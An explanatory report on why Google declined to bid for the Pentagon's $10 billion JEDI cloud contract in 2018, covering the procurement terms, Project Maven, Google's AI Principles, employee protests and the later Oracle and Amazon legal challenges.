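# Google's 2018 decision not to bid for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract

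## What was the JEDI contract, and where did Google stand before October 2018?

On Monday 8 October 2018, Google announced that it would not bid for the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. The contract was for one company to supply cloud computing to the Pentagon for up to ten years and up to $10 billion. Bids were due that Friday, and Google had been one of several companies in the running (Detrick, 2018). Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, the rules it had published in June on its use of AI, and that its government certifications did not cover parts of the contract.

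### What the Pentagon wanted to buy

A cloud provider runs data centres and rents out the machines in them. Instead of buying servers and hiring people to maintain them, customers pay for the storage and computing they use, and can change the amount from day to day. JEDI covered two kinds of cloud service. With infrastructure as a service, the provider supplies processors, storage and networks, and the customer installs its own operating systems and programs. With platform as a service, the provider also supplies the operating systems, and the customer manages only its applications.

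Different parts of the Pentagon had bought more than 500 clouds, each with its own contract and security arrangements, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (2020). James Mattis, then defence secretary, worried that military systems could not share information and that nobody secured them consistently. In August 2017 he visited technology companies on the West Coast, including Amazon and Google. Defense One's *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly* (2018) cites anonymous officials who said that he had deep reservations about a department-wide move to the cloud before the trip and returned convinced. On 13 September his deputy, Patrick Shanahan, signed a memorandum that started the JEDI procurement.

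The final request for proposals came out on 26 July 2018. It called for one supplier to handle unclassified, Secret and Top Secret data, from offices in the United States to what the military calls the tactical edge, meaning aircraft carriers, forward bases and infantry patrols, where connections are poor or absent. The contract ran for two years, and the Pentagon could then extend it by three years, another three, and a final two. The $10 billion was a ceiling, and the Pentagon guaranteed the winner only $1 million. Military users would buy services through task orders, which were individual purchases at fixed prices from the supplier's catalogue. One clause let the supplier add new services to that catalogue as they reached the commercial market, if the Pentagon's contracting officer agreed. A bidder in 2018 therefore could not list everything it might be selling to the military in 2028.

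JEDI's expected share of the Pentagon's computing depended on the measure. Shanahan told reporters in April 2018 that it represented less than 20 percent of the department's cloud capacity, according to Defense One's *JEDI Will Be Just One of Many Clouds, Says Pentagon’s No. 2* (2018), and The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon’s $10 billion cloud-computing race* gave the officials' figure as about 16 percent. Bruggink (2019), the judge who later heard a challenge by the software company Oracle, cited a planning document from April 2018 in *Oracle America, Inc. v. The United States* with the goal that JEDI should host 80 percent of all Pentagon applications. Cloud capacity and applications are different measures, so both figures may be true. But i360Gov, summarising a report by Federal News Network, warned that the lower figure could drastically understate the importance of the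 award, and the 80 percent goal is more informative for a company asking what its machines would end up doing.

### Security approvals and the gates

A commercial cloud needs security approval before a US agency can put its data there. The government-wide Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) approves services at Low, Moderate or High level. Moderate is for data whose loss or exposure would seriously harm an agency. The Pentagon adds its own impact levels (IL2, IL4, IL5 and IL6). IL5 covers sensitive unclassified data, and IL6 covers data classified up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency grants approvals at these levels, and the National Security Agency handles approvals for Top Secret data.

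Bids also had to pass JEDI's own seven "gate criteria" before evaluators compared them with each other. A bid that failed any one of the criteria was not evaluated further.

| Gate | What the bidder had to show |
|---|---|
| 1.1 Elastic usage | JEDI would make up less than half of all use of its network, computing and storage, judged on figures for January and February 2018 |
| 1.2 High availability and failover | Enough separate, approved data centres to keep running if some failed |
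| 1.3 Commerciality | The US government accounted for less than half of its cloud revenue |
| 1.4 Offering independence | Customers could buy storage, computing and networking without having to take particular software too |
| 1.5 Automation | Automatic control of access, set-up, billing and security rules |
| 1.6 Marketplace | An online shop for its own services and those of other companies |
| 1.7 Data | Ability to store and retrieve petabytes (millions of gigabytes) |

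Gate 1.2 caused the most trouble. It required at least three existing data centres in the United States, at least 150 miles apart and able to take over one another's work automatically. All three had to support at least one infrastructure service and one platform service that already held FedRAMP Moderate authorisation when the bid was submitted. Pentagon officials wanted three so that the service would keep running if two failed at once. Evaluators later excluded IBM under this gate, and Oracle conceded in court that it could not have met the requirement when it bid.

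Companies could bid for JEDI without Secret-level approval, although two members of Congress complained that it was required and that only one company could meet the requirement. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that the winner had 180 days after the award to meet the Secret standard and 270 days to meet the Top Secret standard. Still, in December 2018 Amazon was the only company with Secret-level (IL6) approval, so any other winner would have had to build that capability before the deadline.

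### One supplier or several

US procurement rules prefer several suppliers for contracts of this type, so the Pentagon's contracting officer had to justify choosing one. In July 2018 she gave three reasons. First, a company sure of receiving every order would offer better prices, because it could count on recovering what it spent on classified and battlefield systems. Second, each task order would cost $127,851.84 to award by competition, against $2,595.71 with a single supplier. Third, with several suppliers, staff would have to connect the clouds by hand, which would open security holes and make it harder to pool data for analysis and machine learning.

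She expected 4,032 orders a year and estimated the saving over ten years at more than $500 million, but her own unit costs produce about that sum in a single year, so either the number of orders or the total is wrong. When the inspectors asked for her calculations, she provided none and said the estimates were based on her team's professional experience. The inspectors still judged her decision reasonable, and the security argument does not depend on the cost estimate.

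Congress had also demanded an explanation. In a report that May, the Pentagon argued that scattering its information "across a multitude of clouds" would make it harder to use (Capaccio, 2018). Federal News Network quoted the report's argument that security within a cloud is largely automatic, while links between clouds need manual configuration. Officials also cited the CIA, which had taken a single supplier in 2013 while its staff learned how clouds work. The choice was not meant to be permanent, and the Pentagon's spokesperson, Dana White, said in April 2018 that the department would look at the market again after the first two years (Cronk, 2018).

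The Pentagon asked the industry for views in October 2017, before it drafted any terms, and Amazon's competitors objected to using a single supplier. In the replies Bruggink quoted, Microsoft argued that "competition drives innovation" and warned against "a single point of failure". IBM thought that a sole supplier would raise the risk of the whole deployment failing, and Oracle thought that it would hold back new technology. Google urged the Pentagon not to become "beholden to monolithic solutions or single cloud providers", eleven months before it withdrew. Amazon disagreed, arguing that one supplier would make systems more consistent and easier to maintain. Each company's position matched its own interest, since Amazon was the largest provider, already ran the CIA's cloud, and seemed to its rivals certain to win a contract for a single supplier.

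The replies may have come too late to change much. An internal summary dated 6 November 2017 already gave a single award as the strategy, and the replies arrived on 17 November. However, Ellen Lord, the senior official who chaired the steering group, remembered the question as still open in January 2018.

### How Google became a contender

Google disliked the format but prepared to compete. In April 2018 a senior defence official told Defense One that the race was between Amazon, Microsoft and Google, with Oracle a distant fourth, and called Google's AI research its "key differentiator". Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, had made government contracts central to her strategy, according to BNN Bloomberg (2018). While Amazon and Microsoft attended public events about JEDI, Google kept its interest out of the press, and employees told Defense One that company leaders had hidden it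 from staff as well. By then, those leaders were facing an employee revolt over another Pentagon contract.

That job was Project Maven, which uses machine learning to label objects in drone footage to help Air Force analysts pick out targets. Google joined in late 2017, and its role stayed secret for months (The Intercept, 2019). It worked as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, under terms that barred either company from issuing a press release without the other's consent.

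The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes September 2017 emails from Google's sales team. Aileen Black, who led sales to the US government, wrote that Maven was "directly related" to a 13 September memo about moving the Pentagon "aggressively to the cloud". She added that the Pentagon was "really fast tracking" Google's cloud security certification, which she called "priceless".

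The Intercept inferred that Black was referring to JEDI. She did not name the contract in the passages the outlet printed, and the memo was not among the leaked emails. The inference is a good one, because Shanahan signed his cloud memorandum on the date she gave. A defence official told Defense One that Maven was a "pathfinder" for later work between Google and the Pentagon. This evidence suggests that the sales team valued Maven for more than its fee, but it does not prove that Google took on Maven in order to win JEDI, which in September 2017 had no published terms and was ten months from a final request for proposals.

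The size of that fee is disputed. Greene told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. Black wrote in an email that the whole deal was worth $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and she expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept treated the last figure as revenue that Google hoped to earn, but Black wrote that spending "is budgeted at" that level, which could equally mean the budget of the whole programme, shared among contractors. Google declined to discuss the emails, so the gap between $9 million and $15 million remains unexplained.

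The same people expected trouble. Black wanted "to keep Google under the radar", according to an email published by The Intercept (2019), but she also warned that the news would get out eventually and asked whether it would be better for Google to release it on its own terms. Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, called the subject "red meat to the media". Google made no announcement, and the story broke in March 2018.

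Google publicly defended its role by saying it had supplied open-source object-recognition software, available to any cloud customer, which flagged images for human review. An internal timeline obtained by The Intercept describes closer involvement, with engineers visiting an Air Force base to meet the analysts who would use the product, continuing to refine it with the military, and considering "more challenging use-cases". About 3,100 employees had signed a letter against the project by April, and the number later passed 4,000, roughly 5 percent of full-time staff according to BNN Bloomberg. The Intercept counted about a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018) wrote of dozens in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*.

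Greene held a meeting about Maven in April. She reportedly regretted that Google had signed the Maven contract without ethical principles in place, and promised that it would have them before it committed to more such work. She repeated that Google would not build weapons but did not define "weapons". Several employees told Defense One afterwards that they were surprised to hear the company might pursue JEDI. They expected many colleagues to object to cloud services that supported combat even indirectly, not only to AI in weapons. The Pentagon noticed the dissent, and the senior official called it "baggage" that made Google a less attractive partner.

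### The AI Principles

In early June 2018 Google decided not to renew its Maven contract, which was to run out the following year. Days later, on 7 June, it published the AI Principles, as the Associated Press reported in CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*. The document opens with seven general aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and keeping AI under human direction. It then names four kinds of application for which Google would not design or deploy AI:

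- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- tools for collecting or exploiting information in surveillance that breaks "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

The first item was weaker than it sounded, because Google could still go ahead with a risky technology if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The ban on weapons had no such exception, though its scope depended heavily on the meaning of "principal purpose" and "directly".

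The principles allowed work with governments and armed forces in "many other areas", including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and Google promised to look for more of it. Running a cloud for an army was on neither the list of permitted work nor the list of prohibited work. For cases in between, staff were supposed to consider how easily someone could adapt a technology to a harmful use, how widely available it already was, how large its effect would be, and whether Google was providing general-purpose tools or building something to order. JEDI was hard to judge by these criteria because it mostly called for general-purpose computing, but the Pentagon wanted it partly for troops in combat.

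## Why did Google decide not to bid?

In its statement of 8 October 2018, Google said first that it "couldn't be assured that [the contract] would align with our AI Principles", and second that parts of the contract were "out of scope with our current government certifications". The Spokesman-Review reported that Google also said it would have offered "a compelling solution for portions of it" if JEDI had been open to several suppliers. Google did not say which principle was at stake or which certifications it lacked.

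Google never submitted a bid, although headlines such as TechRadar's *Google withdraws $10bn Pentagon cloud bid amid ethical concerns* give the impression that it withdrew one. According to Bruggink, four companies submitted proposals on 12 October: Amazon, Microsoft, IBM and Oracle. The Pentagon therefore never evaluated a Google proposal against the gate criteria, so nobody can say for certain how one would have fared.

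Aileen Black, the Google sales executive whose emails about Project Maven had leaked, gave a fuller explanation in an interview with Federal News Network (2018). She repeated both reasons, linked the first to the Pentagon's choice of a single supplier, and denied that Maven had affected the decision. Outsiders had two other explanations, that Google was likely to lose and that its employees had forced it out.

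### Could a hosting contract breach the AI Principles?

The ban on weapons applied to technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, and that is not the principal purpose of renting storage and processors to an entire government department. A rented server is also not in itself an AI application.

But the Department of Defense's *Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Statement of Objectives (SOO)* (2018) also required the supplier to offer data analysis tools such as machine learning in every setting, including classified sites and devices cut off from any network. The supplier also had to provide rugged portable computers and transportable data centres "suitable for the full range of military operations". Intelligence agencies and allied countries could become users, which made Google's rule on surveillance relevant too. The department's *JEDI Cloud Questions and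 Answers (Q&A) Matrix for Final RFP* (2018) confirmed that, for one of the sample orders, bidders had to include the cost of training algorithms.

Google had promised to weigh four factors in unclear cases, and for JEDI they conflict. The primary purpose was general computing, which favours a bid, although customers can use it for harmful purposes. Uniqueness also favours a bid. A Pentagon study cited by Bruggink found "significant overlaps" among the providers' services and concluded that any of them would meet most of the department's needs, so the military would have lost little if Google refused. Scale counts against a bid, because JEDI was meant to serve the whole department, at every level of secrecy, for up to ten years. The nature of Google's involvement is harder to judge. Google could have run the unclassified service from its ordinary data centres, but it would also have had to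 build separate classified infrastructure, supply equipment for the field and advise military users on designing and fixing their systems.

JEDI did not clearly violate any of Google's AI Principles at the time of signing. Google was suitably cautious in saying only that it could not be sure of staying within them.

Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had already acknowledged part of the problem on the day the Principles came out, when she wrote on Google's blog that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". In the same post she promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, office software, healthcare and "other forms of cloud initiatives", so she evidently did not think this lack of control ruled out military cloud work in general. If the Principles kept Google out of JEDI, the reason must have been something specific to that contract.

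Black attributed the decision to JEDI's use of a single supplier. She did not explain why this mattered, but her reasoning was presumably that when several companies share a contract, one that objects to a particular job can leave it to the others. Under JEDI, every order would have gone to the same company.

The Department of Defense's *Draft JEDI Cloud RFP* (March 2018) shows how little freedom the winning contractor might have had. Under the draft, the contractor could not end the contract on its own initiative, change its licence terms without agreement, or audit the government's use of its software. During a dispute, it had to keep working and follow the contracting officer's decisions. These rules overrode any conflicting provisions in its usual terms of use. The Pentagon revised the solicitation before July, so the final wording may have been different.

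Google would also have had trouble keeping new AI tools away from the military. The clause that let new services into the catalogue also required the supplier to report each one to the contracting officer within five days of its commercial release. In June, Greene had responded to calls to cancel Maven by writing that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". Under that rule, Google could not have quit JEDI if it came to dislike the work.

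Black's argument has two problems. The smaller one is that, as the Department of Defense told bidders, nothing in the contract forced military users to choose JEDI. An agency could therefore have taken a sensitive job to another cloud, though the agency, not Google, would have made that choice.

The larger problem is that Google could not have seen what its customers were doing even if JEDI had used several suppliers. Users would set up their own machines through an online portal, normally in under two minutes, and could keep the encryption keys to their data. A company can refuse an order under a multiple-award contract, but once it accepts, it has little way of knowing what the customer runs. Greene's admission applies to those contracts too. The single award made a conflict with the Principles harder to escape, but a multiple-award contract would also have carried the risk of one.

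### Did the missing certifications rule out a bid?

Google had a lower level of security approval than the two leading bidders. In March 2018 it received provisional certification to handle government data at the Moderate level, according to a Reuters report on Firstpost. Microsoft had reached IL5 and Amazon IL6. Black told Federal News Network that there were "some compliance or specifications that we do not meet", and the outlet listed IL6 among them.

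But IL6 was not due until months after the award, and a company needed only the FedRAMP Moderate authorisation in Gate 1.2 when it bid. Several bidders asked for more time to get even that. The Pentagon refused, though it agreed in August to accept authorisation from either a single federal agency or FedRAMP's joint board. FCW (2018) wrote that the later deadlines for the higher standards seemed designed to calm fears that the Pentagon had written JEDI for Amazon.

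Google's Moderate certification may therefore have been enough for the first stage, although Reuters did not report how many data centres it covered. Black did not say which other specifications Google failed to meet, so one of them could still have been an obstacle.

A company could compete without IL6, as Microsoft did. It passed all seven gates and eventually won the contract. Evaluators found deficiencies that made both Microsoft's and Amazon's first proposals "unawardable", but they kept both companies in the competition. John Weiler of the IT Acquisition Advisory Council was wrong, at least about the gates, when he told FCW that no company except Amazon could meet the combination of requirements.

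Still, Google had further to go than Microsoft. It would have had a month after the post-award kickoff meeting to meet stricter standards than FedRAMP Moderate for unclassified data. Within nine months, it would have needed physically isolated infrastructure for Secret and Top Secret data, in at least three data centres for each level.

One company complained to the Pentagon that bidders would have to either spend heavily on data centres before they knew who had won or propose something that met the minimum requirements but had little long-term value. The Pentagon kept the deadlines and clarified only that classified and unclassified data centres could share a site. It guaranteed the winner just $1 million in orders, so spending heavily in advance was a considerable risk for a company in Google's position.

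Google could also have looked for a partner. The Pentagon accepted bids from teams and joint ventures as long as their combined proposal met every requirement. Google said it would have offered "portions" of the work under a different contract, but this doesn't fully explain its decision, because it might have supplied portions of JEDI as part of a team. It had already worked on Maven as a subcontractor. However, a partner with the right approvals would probably have been a competitor, and Black did not say whether Google had considered teaming up with one.

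The certification gap made a bid more expensive and less likely to succeed. On the evidence available, it did not make one impossible.

### Was Google likely to lose?

Some observers doubted Google's chances well before October. *Google Staff AI Revolt Jeopardizes Pentagon Cloud Deals* (Bergen, 2018) reported in June that Google had been a long shot even before the protests over Maven, because it had less experience than Microsoft, IBM and Oracle with the older business systems that large agencies prefer. James Bach, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, found it hard to imagine the Pentagon choosing "to completely go the Google way" with so much sensitive data. But the defence official who spoke to Defense One in April had counted Google among the serious contenders.

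Alfred Rivera, a former senior official at the Defense Information Systems Agency, was not surprised when Google dropped out. He gave three reasons in the Federal News Network article:

- Google had been reluctant to build separate infrastructure for a customer, which he believed JEDI would require.
- It was also unwilling to give the Pentagon direct access to its systems for security oversight, for example by letting officials review its code.
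- He was not confident that Google could help the military move its old systems into the cloud.

The solicitation supports some of this. It required physical separation only for the classified infrastructure, so Google could have served unclassified users from its ordinary data centres. Rivera's claim about oversight is better supported, since the supplier had to undergo continuous audits and, when asked, report on the specific servers, networks and software behind the service.

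His point about old systems is harder to assess. The supplier had to offer advice and technical help, but in two of the sample orders the Department of Defense told bidders to assume that its own staff would install and manage the software. Weakness with old systems would have hurt Google with many military customers, but Google would not necessarily have lost the competition because of it.

Black herself came close to giving a commercial explanation. She said that every company wants to pursue contracts as large as JEDI, but that it made sense for Google to support the government in other ways, given its market position, its way of selling and its principles. The first two considerations are commercial. A company that expects to lose has good reason to avoid the cost of a proposal, and Google may also have preferred to cite its principles rather than its weak position as the reason for not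 bidding. No public document shows how likely Google's managers thought they were to win.

### How much did employees matter?

The Tech Workers Coalition, which wants employees to have a say in tech companies' decisions, disputed Google's explanation. In a post quoted by CircleID (2018), it wrote that Google had fully intended to bid, had spent a lot of money and executives' time courting military officials, and had "only dropped out due to sustained employee pressure". It also told Bloomberg, in a remark reprinted by Gizmodo, that tech workers "have significant power, and are increasingly willing to use it".

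Part of this account is well supported. Google had been pursuing JEDI for months, and employees objected to more than Maven. On 1 June, when Greene told staff that Google would not renew the Maven contract, several employees told Bergen that they opposed further Pentagon contracts because those would support similar work. One protester wrote in an email that day that Greene had also said Google would not pursue "similar" contracts with the Pentagon. She did not discuss JEDI at the meeting, so employees could reasonably wonder whether JEDI counted as similar.

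The word "only" is harder to justify. The coalition cited no internal document and nobody involved in the decision, and it had an interest in claiming a victory. Black had the opposite interest, since her job was to sell to the government and she would not have wanted customers to think a staff petition could end a deal.

Black's denial is also hard to reconcile with her first reason. Greene had written that Google saw the need for principles when it first considered the Maven contract, and Google published them after thousands of employees had protested that contract. If the Principles kept Google out of JEDI, then Maven was at least an indirect cause. Black may have meant only that Google was not reacting directly to the protest.

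Google also gave the Principles as its first reason, which risked more trouble with the Pentagon. Its decision to leave Maven had angered people in Washington, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had met senior defence officials the week before to ease tensions. Google could have withdrawn more quietly by citing only the certifications, but citing the Principles gave its employees something they wanted to hear. This suggests that either the ethical concern or the pressure behind it was real, although it is weak evidence for how much each mattered.

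### Kurian's account in 2021

Three years later, Google put the technical reason first instead. On 11 November 2021, Thomas Kurian, who had replaced Greene as head of Google Cloud, published a blog post about the Pentagon's next cloud contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC). In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, he wrote that Google "was not in a position to bid" for JEDI because its technology was not ready for the various classification levels and other technical requirements. He described the conflict with the Principles only as a possibility.

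If Kurian meant only the classification levels, he overstated the obstacle, because those approvals were not due until after the award. He may have had a stronger case on the other requirements, which he did not list. His account also suited Google's circumstances. In 2018 its employees had been harder to satisfy than the Pentagon, but in 2021 it had to persuade the Pentagon to give it work. It could say that it had since fixed its technology, whereas a conflict with principles still in force would have needed more explanation.

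A combination of reasons fits the evidence better than either official version. Bidding would have been expensive, and Google's prospects were doubtful. The contract would also have left Google little control over the work, and many of its employees opposed it. Google might have accepted any one of these problems alone.

Google's later conduct does not settle which reason mattered most, although each explanation leads to a different prediction:

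| If the main reason was | Google should later have |
|---|---|
| The AI Principles, as Black explained them | Refused any contract that gave it no choice of work, even with full certification |
| Missing certifications | Obtained the approvals and then bid, whether or not there was a single supplier |
| Poor odds | Returned when it could win a share without beating Amazon outright |
| Employee pressure | Returned when that pressure weakened |

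The Pentagon awarded JWCC to four companies, including Google, in December 2022. This fits every explanation in the table, because by then Google could share the work and had a better claim to be technically ready. Google's response could have distinguished Black's explanation from Kurian's only if the Pentagon had offered it another single-award contract on JEDI's terms once it was fully certified.

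More recent events are no easier to interpret. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite an open letter from nearly 600 employees. Current and former staff told the magazine that workers had lost much of the influence they had at the time of Maven. This is consistent with employee pressure having been decisive in 2018, but Google had also dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025, so the Principles were no longer an obstacle either.

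Internal records would be better evidence. Google left a Pentagon competition for drone-swarm technology in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). No comparable record about JEDI has become public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google's reviewers ever ruled on the contract, or whether its managers had already decided that the bid was not worth the money.

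## How did others react, and what became of JEDI?

Several of the people who criticised Google's decision had a commercial interest in JEDI. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was more concerned with how companies and the military should deal with each other. Wagner reported in *Google announces withdrawal from DoD's JEDI cloud contract* (2018) that Work called relations between Google and the Pentagon "quite fraught". Work said Google was entitled to judge whether the Pentagon met its standards, but should explain its concerns and ask how the military would use its technology. This is sensible advice for a single project such as Maven, but it would have been harder to follow with JEDI, because the Pentagon could not have told Google what its staff would run on the servers over ten years.

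The Spokesman-Review also quoted William Schneider Jr., a former acquisitions official in the Reagan administration, who said that big defence contractors display American flags in their front offices, while at Google "you may see a place to recharge your Fitbit" but no sign of a patriotic identity. He spoke in a briefing that he said Microsoft and Oracle, both competitors for JEDI, had funded. Office decoration is poor evidence of a company's loyalties, but the remark shows how Google's rivals could use its discomfort with military work against it in Washington.

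A week after Google dropped out, Amazon was still the favourite to win the contract, and Microsoft, IBM and Oracle were also competing, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Will ‘Continue to Support’ Defense Department, Jeff Bezos Says*.

### The argument over military work

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, was asked about defence contracts at a Wired magazine event in San Francisco on 15 October. South China Morning Post's *Amazon’s Jeff Bezos says tech companies should work with US military* quoted him as saying that "this country is going to be in trouble" if big technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. He considered the work important even if it was unpopular, according to AFP's *Bezos defends Amazon effort for Pentagon cloud project* (2018). Amazon was bidding for JEDI at the time, but Bezos made the same case in December 2019, after it had lost. Engadget's *Jeff Bezos*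 (2019) reported that he also promised to keep seeking military business, so his consistency does not show whether he spoke from conviction or self-interest.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a fuller defence in a post on Microsoft's blog later that October. He argued that everyone who lives in the United States depends on its armed forces, so the military should have the best technology available. He acknowledged that the military's record was not perfect and that AI raised new dangers, including weapons that act on their own. But he said that civilians control the military through the president, Congress and the courts, and that past laws on weapons had proved vital. Smith wanted Microsoft to help shape the rules for AI through those institutions, and he thought a company that left the market would have less opportunity to do so.

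This is a good argument against leaving decisions about war to technology companies. Smith's claim about influence is weaker. JEDI gave the supplier little say over how the military used its servers, and a company can advise Congress without selling to the military. Being a supplier might make its advice better informed or more welcome, but Smith gave no example of a contract that had done this for Microsoft.

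Some of his own employees had already published an open letter on Medium on 12 October, the day bids were due, asking Microsoft not to compete. Medium confirmed that Microsoft employees had written the letter, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. But the letter was anonymous, so it is hard to compare its support with that of the Google letter against Maven, which thousands had signed.

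The Microsoft employees did not accept that JEDI was ordinary office computing. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* reported that they quoted a Pentagon official saying the programme "is truly about increasing the lethality of our department". They wrote in *An open letter to Microsoft*, reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that they had joined the company expecting their technology not to cause "harm or human suffering". In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, they also asked how people who build and maintain cloud services could know whether their work was helping with "profiling, surveillance, or killing".

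The employees answered the objection that another company would do the job anyway by saying that workers there should refuse too, and that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In its strongest form, their argument is that people share responsibility for the foreseeable uses of what they build, especially when the customer has announced a lethal purpose and they cannot check what happens afterwards. A competitor's willingness to help does not remove that responsibility. The employees also cited the protests at Google as an example of how refusal can spread.

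Microsoft submitted its bid that day. Smith later offered to help employees who objected to a project find other work within the company. This would protect someone assigned to a military team, but it would do less for an engineer who maintained the commercial cloud, which ordinary customers would share with JEDI's unclassified users. The offer also left the employees' question about limits unanswered.

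The two sides disagreed most about whether civilian control was enough of a safeguard. Smith trusted it, while the employees pointed out that the Trump administration would oversee the project. Because JEDI could run for ten years, both were also judging future governments.

### From four bidders to two

The DoD Office of Inspector General counted seven proposals on 12 October, but three contained nothing on the gate criteria, so evaluators could assess only four.

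Oracle and IBM both objected to the Pentagon's choice of a single supplier. Oracle had filed a protest in August with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal contracts, and IBM filed a similar one on 10 October. GAO's *Matter of: Oracle America, Inc.* (2018) describes a hearing at which the deputy director of the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon technology team that started the procurement, explained the choice. He said that moving to one company's cloud was "a big lift already" and that the department lacked the technical expertise to work well with several companies at once.

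GAO denied Oracle's protest on 14 November. Oracle took its case to the US Court of Federal Claims on 6 December, and five days later GAO dismissed IBM's protest because the same issues were now before the court. On 10 April 2019 the Pentagon told IBM and Oracle that they were out of the competition. IBM had failed Gate 1.2, on data centres, and Oracle had failed Gate 1.1, on capacity.

### Why Oracle lost

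Oracle proved that the Pentagon had made a legal error and still lost the case.

Two officials had to approve using a single supplier, under different rules. The contracting officer gave three reasons, which Bruggink, the trial judge, found reasonable. US law also prohibited awarding a contract of more than $112 million to a single supplier unless a senior official certified that one of four exceptions applied. Ellen Lord, the under secretary in charge of acquisition, chose the exception for contracts that consist only of fixed-price orders for services "for which prices are established in the contract".

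JEDI did not fit that description. The clause that would have made Google offer its new AI tools to the military also meant that the supplier would sell services that did not exist when the contract began, so the contract could not contain prices for them. The government replied that the law did not say when a price had to be established, and that setting one before anybody placed an order was enough. Bruggink rejected this argument in July 2019. An appeals court agreed with him on 2 September 2020 in *Oracle America, Inc. v. United States* (Bryson, 2020), because the law sets conditions that a contract must meet when it is awarded.

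| Who decided, and when | Contracting officer's reasons | Lord's exception |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, November 2018 | Reasonable | Consistent with the law |
| Court of Federal Claims, July 2019 | Reasonable | Did not fit JEDI |
| Inspector general, April 2020 | Reasonable | Consistent with the law |
| Appeals court, September 2020 | No longer in dispute | Did not fit JEDI |

To win, however, Oracle also had to show that without the error it would have had "a substantial chance of securing the contract". It had conceded that it did not meet Gate 1.2's security standard when it bid. Oracle argued that a contract for several suppliers might have had different gates, and that the Pentagon, not a judge, should decide what those gates would have been.

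Bruggink accepted that some of the gates might reflect the amount of data a single supplier would handle, but he did not think the security standard did, since it was the department's minimum for even its least sensitive data. Using several clouds would make security harder, so he concluded that the Pentagon's concerns would "ratchet up, not down". He found that Oracle would have failed Gate 1.2 whether the contract went to one supplier or several. The appeals court reviewed this finding only for clear error and found none.

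Oracle obtained the missing authorisation during the case, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Lack of Prejudice Will Sink Even a 'Meritorious' Protest* (2020). This did not help, because the judges considered only Oracle's position when it filed the protest. The single award therefore survived even though it had no valid legal justification. Amazon and Microsoft had met the gate criteria and could have shown harm more easily, but Amazon preferred a single supplier and Microsoft had won the contract.

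Oracle's other main complaint was that officials with ties to Amazon had corrupted the process. The inspectors found that one of them, Deap Ubhi, had worked on early research for JEDI while negotiating a job with Amazon, and had lied about it. They also found that another official, Stacy Cummings, had joined discussions about the procurement while owning $15,001 to $50,000 of Microsoft stock. They concluded that neither official had affected the result, and the courts refused to overturn the contracting officer's similar conclusion about the officials linked to Amazon.

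### Microsoft's win and Amazon's lawsuit

Amazon and Microsoft spent the spring and summer of 2019 correcting their proposals. President Trump disliked Bezos, whose newspaper, The Washington Post, covered the Trump administration critically. Opponents of the single award had tried to exploit this as early as March 2018, when a group called Less Government ran a full-page newspaper advertisement warning Trump that the Pentagon was about to reward "Administration-enemy Jeff Bezos". On 18 July 2019 Trump told reporters that he had received "tremendous complaints" about JEDI and would look at it closely.

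Six days later the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, announced a review. On 7 October he withdrew from decisions about JEDI because his son worked for IBM, and his deputy, David Norquist, ordered the procurement to continue unchanged. The Pentagon awarded the contract to Microsoft on 25 October 2019. Within an hour, it mistakenly sent Amazon 13 unredacted evaluation reports on Microsoft's proposal. Officials noticed only when Amazon replied with 265 questions, some of them about details of that proposal.

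The next day CNN published an extract from a book by Guy Snodgrass, former chief speechwriter to the previous defence secretary, James Mattis. Snodgrass wrote that Trump had called Mattis in the summer of 2018 and told him to "screw Amazon" by shutting it out of the bidding. He wrote that Mattis told his staff they would not do it.

Amazon sued on 9 December 2019. It alleged serious errors in the evaluation and improper pressure from Trump, who it said saw Bezos as his "political enemy" (Decker and Nix, 2020, *Oracle loses appeal in $10 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract dispute*).

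On 13 February 2020 the Court of Federal Claims ordered work on JEDI to stop while the case continued. Bidders had priced several sample orders, and the judge thought Amazon was likely to prove that evaluators had misjudged part of Microsoft's answer to one of them, on hosting applications and data. The injunction rested on this point, which was much narrower than the issue of Trump's behaviour. In March the Pentagon asked for permission to reassess that part of Microsoft's answer, and Amazon objected.

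### What the inspectors could not ask

In a report released on 15 April 2020, the inspector general described the choice of a single supplier as lawful, but noted that Bruggink had disagreed about Lord's exception and that an appeal was pending. In September, the appeals court also disagreed with the inspectors about the exception.

The inspectors' findings about Trump were incomplete. They interviewed more than 80 people, but Pentagon lawyers, citing a "presidential communications privilege", told seven witnesses, including Esper and Norquist, not to answer questions about communications with the White House. The White House eventually offered written answers but would not say how many questions it would allow. The inspectors declined the offer because they could not have asked follow-up questions.

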